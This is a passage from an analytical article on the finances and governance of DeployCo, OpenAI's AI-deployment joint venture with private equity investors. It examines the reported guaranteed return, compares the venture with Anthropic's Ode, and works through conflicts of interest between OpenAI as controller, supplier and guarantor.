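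OpenAI's promise might also be a contract separate from the units. The units could then remain equity, but OpenAI would have to record a liability for the promise. PwC, another accounting firm, quotes a definition of guarantees that includes promises to pay a security's owner based on changes in its value. The reported promise to DeployCo's investors resembles such a guarantee.

A company must initially record a guarantee at fair value, according to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*, though some guarantees are exempt. If the three outcomes in the earlier table were equally likely, OpenAI's average payment would be $1.32 billion. The fair value would be lower because the payment is years away, but it could still exceed the $500 million share contribution. Paying in OpenAI shares might not avoid a liability. According to Deloitte's *2.8 Guarantee Obligations*, the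 rules for liabilities can apply to a guarantee that the guarantor may settle in a variable number of its own shares.

On the reported terms, the stake behaves more like debt than ordinary equity across a wide range of outcomes. Temporary equity still seems the most likely accounting classification if the exit right is part of the units, because the reports describe a put option but no call option.

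### Why some firms declined

Thoma Bravo and at least one other firm turned down both ventures over their economics, flexibility and profits, according to Vinn and Hu's sources. Orlando Bravo, Thoma Bravo's managing partner, also noted that many of the firm's companies were already using AI tools.

Doubts about DeployCo's profits matter less to an investor with a guarantee, as long as OpenAI can pay. They matter more to a firm seeking a very large gain, which would need DeployCo to do exceptionally well and the cap to be high. The concern about flexibility is harder to answer, because investors have to leave their money in for five years. Axios also heard that backers of one venture may not invest in the other, though Goldman Sachs joined both.

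Sceptics told Vinn and Hu that large firms could already deal directly with the AI companies, and doubted that a joint venture would improve the firms' access or bring in more revenue. They thought some firms were joining because their own investors wanted to see a clear AI strategy. Early access to new models partly answers these doubts, but only if it comes early enough to give the companies the firms own an advantage.

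Supporters can cite the market's expected size as well as the guarantee. TPG is betting that AI services will be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Zhao Ying's summary of the Wall Street Journal report. One of Vinn and Hu's sources said OpenAI expects DeployCo to become profitable but did not say when.

In *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (om.co, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik argued that no healthy business would need to offer such a guarantee. He suspected that OpenAI needed money and that private equity was the last large source left. He also thought the venture would shift the cost of deploying engineers onto the private equity firms.

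Malik wrote this on 23 March, eight days before OpenAI closed a round with $122 billion committed, so private equity was not its last source of money. He made a better point about timing when he noted that only about $25 billion of the $110 billion announced in February was committed for the near term. The guarantee also weakens his claim about costs, because although the investors pay for the engineers at first, OpenAI has to return their money with a large gain if DeployCo fails.

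A guaranteed return of 17.5 per cent may also have looked cheap to OpenAI compared with selling more of its own shares. Those shares rose by an estimated 37 to 53 per cent between spring and November, a gain the guaranteed return would take about two years or more to match. But OpenAI never has to buy back ordinary shares, whereas the guarantee could require it to pay billions of dollars in cash in 2031.

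### Anthropic's offer to investors

Anthropic offered its investors much less protection. One of Reuters' sources said in March that Anthropic was offering common equity, which gives holders no priority over other owners, and Vinn and Hu's sources said it offered no guaranteed return. The next table compares the two ventures, assuming their values change by the same percentage over five years. It keeps the earlier assumptions for DeployCo and assumes that Anthropic's venture has only common equity and issues no new units.

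| Change in the venture's value | Outside investors in DeployCo | Outside investors in Anthropic's venture |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 64 per cent (DeployCo to $5 billion) | Gain 124% | Lose 64% |
| No change (DeployCo at $14 billion) | Gain 124% | No gain or loss |
| Rises by 186 per cent (DeployCo to $40 billion) | Gain 186%, or less if the cap is lower | Gain 186% |

The investors' entry prices help explain the difference. Anthropic's venture was valued at only the cash its owners put in. DeployCo's investors accepted a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, so they had more reason to demand protection in case that price proved too high. OpenAI got a high headline valuation and a large majority stake, but took on much of the risk that DeployCo would turn out to be worth less than that valuation.

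Anthropic's final terms could differ from those Reuters' sources described, because the parties were still negotiating in March. When the venture launched as Ode in July, Hellman & Friedman (2026) listed the investors but not their terms.

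## What OpenAI's control decides and where interests conflict

OpenAI can probably choose DeployCo's managers, clients and acquisitions, because it owns most of the company and reportedly has extra votes. It also supplies DeployCo's models, lends it engineers and competes with it for some clients. A decision that earns OpenAI money as a supplier can therefore cost DeployCo money, and the outside investors may bear part of that cost.

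### Who runs DeployCo

Brad Lightcap ran DeployCo at first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (3 April 2026) described a memo that moved him from chief operating officer to special projects, where he would oversee the joint venture and report directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

On 11 August, three months after DeployCo's launch, Lightcap announced that he was leaving OpenAI to "start something new". He planned to stay for a few more weeks, according to *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026). Channel Insider's *Top OpenAI Executive Brad Lightcap Departs After Nearly Eight Years* reported that OpenAI told Reuters he had already moved away from day-to-day management of its larger organisations and that it expected no effect on teams. Someone else may therefore have been running DeployCo by then,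 but no public report up to early December names a successor.

DeployCo's most senior publicly named executive is Arnaud Fournier, its chief technology officer since April. He also came from OpenAI, where he co-founded the forward deployed engineering team and was its first engineer, according to The Decoder.

Both appointments suggest that OpenAI picks the managers, though no report describes how it does so. Private equity funds often promise their own investors to stop making new investments if certain named managers leave. DeployCo's investors could have asked for similar protection, but no report mentions any.

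### Staff, clients and models

Zhao Ying reports that OpenAI's engineers will join DeployCo only temporarily. OpenAI presumably decides who goes and when they return, so it could recall its best engineers for its own projects. Who pays their salaries is not public.

Reports differ on which clients DeployCo will prioritise. In April the Financial Times wrote that it would mainly serve companies owned by its private equity investors. Zhao Ying later wrote that DeployCo was still choosing its first clients and would favour companies that had long worked with OpenAI. Some companies fit both descriptions, but a buyout firm whose businesses are new to OpenAI might have to wait.

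The order in which DeployCo serves clients matters because it cannot serve them all at once. OpenAI's own projects use one to five engineers each and last from months to years. If DeployCo had 300 engineers working in teams of three, it could serve 100 clients at a time, or 5% of the 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI did not say whether DeployCo's engineers may install competitors' models alongside OpenAI's. OpenAI could use its control to forbid this. That would bring OpenAI more model fees, but DeployCo might lose clients who want a mix of models. They could go to Ode, Anthropic's venture, which does install models from Anthropic's competitors.

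### Acquisitions and new money

OpenAI can probably decide what DeployCo buys, unless the outside investors have a veto. DeployCo's two known deals, for Tomoro and Northslope, mainly add engineers, which should benefit both OpenAI and the investors. Their interests would conflict if OpenAI had DeployCo buy software that was useful mostly in OpenAI's products, because the investors' cash could pay for something that earned DeployCo little.

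The only reported term about future funding is OpenAI's option to add $1 billion. OpenAI's control suggests that it can also decide when DeployCo raises other money, but no reported term confirms this.

OpenAI could also influence the price of new units by changing what it charges DeployCo. If investors valued DeployCo at ten times its annual profit, a $100 million cut in OpenAI's annual charges would add $1 billion to the valuation. New investors would have overpaid if OpenAI later raised its charges again. Careful investors would therefore ask for a long-term supply contract before agreeing on a valuation.

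### Competition for the same clients

OpenAI still has its own forward deployed engineers, led by Colin Jarvis, and also works through consultancies. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Boston Consulting Group, McKinsey, Accenture and Capgemini were training teams on OpenAI's technology, and that OpenAI's engineers would work alongside them at clients. Zhao Ying adds that OpenAI is putting $150 million into a network of consulting partners.

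OpenAI can therefore serve a large company through its own engineers, DeployCo or a consultancy. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised customers "a unified experience" whether they worked with OpenAI, DeployCo or both. This is convenient for customers, but it also means OpenAI can easily keep the most profitable projects and pass the others to DeployCo.

A project can also be profitable for OpenAI while DeployCo loses money on it. Suppose DeployCo loses $2 million installing a system, and OpenAI then makes a $3 million profit selling the client access to its models. OpenAI gains at least $1 million overall. If the outside investors bear 28.6 per cent of DeployCo's loss, they lose about $570,000. A commission for DeployCo on the model sales would reduce the conflict, but it is not known whether DeployCo receives one.

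OpenAI also learns from DeployCo's work. Fournier told The Decoder that customer feedback flows back into model development, and OpenAI said DeployCo would help it find solutions it could take to other organisations. What OpenAI learns could improve the models DeployCo depends on. But OpenAI may get this knowledge for free, and some clients may worry that it will help their competitors.

### A price rise of $100 million a year

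Suppose OpenAI charges DeployCo $100 million a year more for models, and DeployCo cannot pass the increase on to clients. The example is hypothetical because no public report gives the terms on which OpenAI supplies DeployCo, and clients may buy the models from OpenAI directly.

If both sides held ordinary units and OpenAI owned 71.4 per cent of DeployCo, each year's increase would have these effects:

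- OpenAI receives $100 million as the supplier.
- OpenAI loses $71.4 million as an owner, because DeployCo's profit falls.
- The outside investors lose the other $28.6 million, which is OpenAI's net gain.

OpenAI's total revenue would not change, because its consolidated accounts cancel out sales to DeployCo. Its own shareholders would still gain $28.6 million, because less of the group's profit would belong to outside investors.

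OpenAI's net gain would be $40 million if it owned only 60 per cent, and $80 million if its ownership fell to 20 per cent while it kept control through extra votes.

DeployCo might instead pass the whole increase on to its clients. OpenAI would then keep the full $100 million, and DeployCo would lose nothing unless some clients left. But the private equity investors may own many of those clients, and would pay for the increase through them.

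OpenAI might have to share the extra revenue with Microsoft. According to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, a summary of the company's 2025 restructuring, Microsoft would continue to receive 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. If that arrangement still applies and covers sales to DeployCo, OpenAI would keep $80 million of each $100 million, and its net gain at 71.4 per cent ownership would fall to $8.6 million.

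### How the guaranteed return and the cap change the result

Because of the guaranteed return and the cap, the outside investors would not always lose 28.6 per cent of the money. The next table shows the effect of the price rise over five years, excluding any payment to Microsoft. It assumes that DeployCo would otherwise have kept the $500 million in cash, so its value in 2031 is $500 million lower. It also assumes, as before, that the investors are owed $8.96 billion under the guarantee and that OpenAI covers any shortfall. The cap of 25 per cent a year is illustrative.

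| DeployCo's value in 2031, before and after the price rise | Change for the investors | Change for OpenAI as supplier | Change for OpenAI as owner and guarantor | OpenAI's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion, falling to $4.5 billion | None | +$500 million | –$500 million | None |
| $14 billion, falling to $13.5 billion | None | +$500 million | –$500 million | None |
| $40 billion, falling to $39.5 billion | –$143 million | +$500 million | –$357 million | $143 million |
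| $60 billion, falling to $59.5 billion | None | +$500 million | –$500 million | None |

In the first row, DeployCo is worth less than it owes the investors. The price rise increases the shortfall by $500 million, so OpenAI has to pay back everything it gained. In the second row, DeployCo can cover the guaranteed return itself, and the whole loss falls on OpenAI's stake. In the third row, the investors lose money because their 28.6 per cent share is worth more than the guaranteed amount but less than the cap. In the last row, they receive the capped amount with or without the price rise.

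On these assumptions, OpenAI gains from a small price rise only if DeployCo is worth between about $31 billion and $43 billion in 2031. At other values it bears the full cost of whatever it takes from DeployCo, as a sole owner would. If it also had to pay Microsoft a fifth of the revenue, it would lose money.

Participating units pay investors the guaranteed amount first and then a share of the remainder. If the investors had these units with the same cap, they would instead be exposed when DeployCo was worth between about $9 billion and $20 billion. This range is more worrying for them because it includes the launch value of $14 billion.

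Who guarantees the return matters even more. If only DeployCo had promised it, OpenAI would owe nothing in the first row and would keep the whole $500 million, and the investors would lose the same amount.

OpenAI would be most tempted to take cash from DeployCo when OpenAI itself was short of money, which is also when its guarantee would be least reliable. A price rise could work as a cheap loan from DeployCo, because OpenAI would receive the extra money years before it had to cover any shortfall.

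The guarantee also gives the investors less reason to watch for such transfers. If they expect to receive $8.96 billion in any case, they gain little by arguing over the price of models.

A contract could limit the conflict by requiring OpenAI to charge DeployCo no more than it charges other large customers. It could also let directors appointed by the outside investors approve deals between the two companies. Such terms are common when a controlling owner is also a supplier, but it is not known whether DeployCo's contract includes them.

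### The outside investors' other interests

The three consultancies that invested in DeployCo may lose work to it. They also have contacts DeployCo needs. Zhao Ying reports that Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner told the Wall Street Journal that AI companies lack consultancies' access to boards and senior executives. OpenAI disputed this, saying it often discusses AI strategy with boards.

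If DeployCo took over much of the consultancies' business, their investment would only partly make up for the loss. A consultancy that put in a hypothetical $50 million would be owed about $112 million after five years if the guaranteed return compounds. With a cap of 25 per cent a year, it could receive at most $153 million, however many clients it lost to DeployCo. It would therefore have good reason to keep its best clients for itself.

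Private equity firms have an interest in low fees. Suppose a firm owns 80 per cent of a client and 5 per cent of DeployCo, and the client negotiates a $10 million discount. The firm gains $8 million through the client and loses at most $500,000 through DeployCo. It loses nothing through DeployCo if the guaranteed return or the cap fixes what DeployCo owes it. Other investors, such as the consultancies, don't get this benefit.

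A private equity firm can also have an internal conflict. If one of its funds owns the client and another owns the DeployCo units, a high fee moves money from the first fund's investors to the second's. The firm may need to show both groups that it did not choose DeployCo merely to help its own investment.

SoftBank has interests on both sides of any conflict between OpenAI and DeployCo, because SoftBank Corp. invested in DeployCo and its parent, SoftBank Group, owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI. In the simple version of the price example, with ordinary units, the two SoftBank companies together would gain overall unless SoftBank Corp. supplied more than about $520 million, which is 13 per cent of the $4 billion.

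Thrive may be in a similar position. Advent's copy of OpenAI's launch announcement lists it as a founding partner, but the version on OpenAI's website does not. Thrive Capital has bought OpenAI shares from staff, and the Financial Times named it among investors that buy companies and introduce AI into them, or plan to. It could be a shareholder in OpenAI, an investor in DeployCo and the owner of possible DeployCo clients.

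These differences could weaken the outside investors if they have to vote together to block a decision by OpenAI, because some of them may gain more from the decision than they lose through DeployCo.

### The bar on backing both ventures

Axios reported in May, citing sources, that investors in DeployCo could not invest in Anthropic's venture, and vice versa. OpenAI did not mention the rule in its launch announcement.

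An investor with a board seat might learn about prices, clients and upcoming models, so both AI companies have reason to keep this information from a competitor's partners. The rule also makes each investor's support more valuable, since a private equity firm that joins one venture is more likely to recommend it to the companies it owns. Axios described a bar on investing but did not report that companies owned by the investors must avoid the other venture's services.

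Goldman Sachs is the exception, and Axios suggested this is because both AI companies wanted the bank's help with their stock market listings. If so, Goldman Sachs has reason to stay on good terms with both companies and may be reluctant to challenge OpenAI's decisions at DeployCo. Its access to information about both ventures is also a risk unless it separates the teams responsible for them.

### The OpenAI Foundation's control

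The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, can appoint and remove the company's directors, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. It could replace them if it objected to how they ran DeployCo. No report describes a direct right for the foundation to choose DeployCo's managers.

Because OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also consider its public purpose when they decide how to use its votes in DeployCo. But DeployCo is a separate LLC, and its managers do not automatically have the same duty. A Delaware LLC can adopt a public benefit purpose by stating it in its public certificate, but there are no reports that DeployCo has done so.

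OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware for its 2025 restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that both states made oversight by Zico Kolter a key part of their agreements with the company. Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of new models.

Whether these commitments directly bind DeployCo depends on whether OpenAI made them only for itself or also for the companies it controls. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* describes the Foundation's powers over OpenAI Group and its models but does not discuss subsidiaries. A parent's promise does not normally bind a subsidiary that has not signed it. But a parent can promise to make its subsidiaries comply, and OpenAI's control of DeployCo would let it keep such a promise.

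The committee can affect DeployCo in any case, because DeployCo relies on OpenAI's models. If the committee halted a release, DeployCo's engineers could not install the new model, and the outside investors might lose their early access to it. A power over model releases alone might not cover systems that DeployCo builds with models already on sale, such as an AI agent for a bank, even though these could create new risks.

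A long halt could also be expensive for OpenAI, because its stake in DeployCo would lose value and it might have to cover a shortfall as guarantor.
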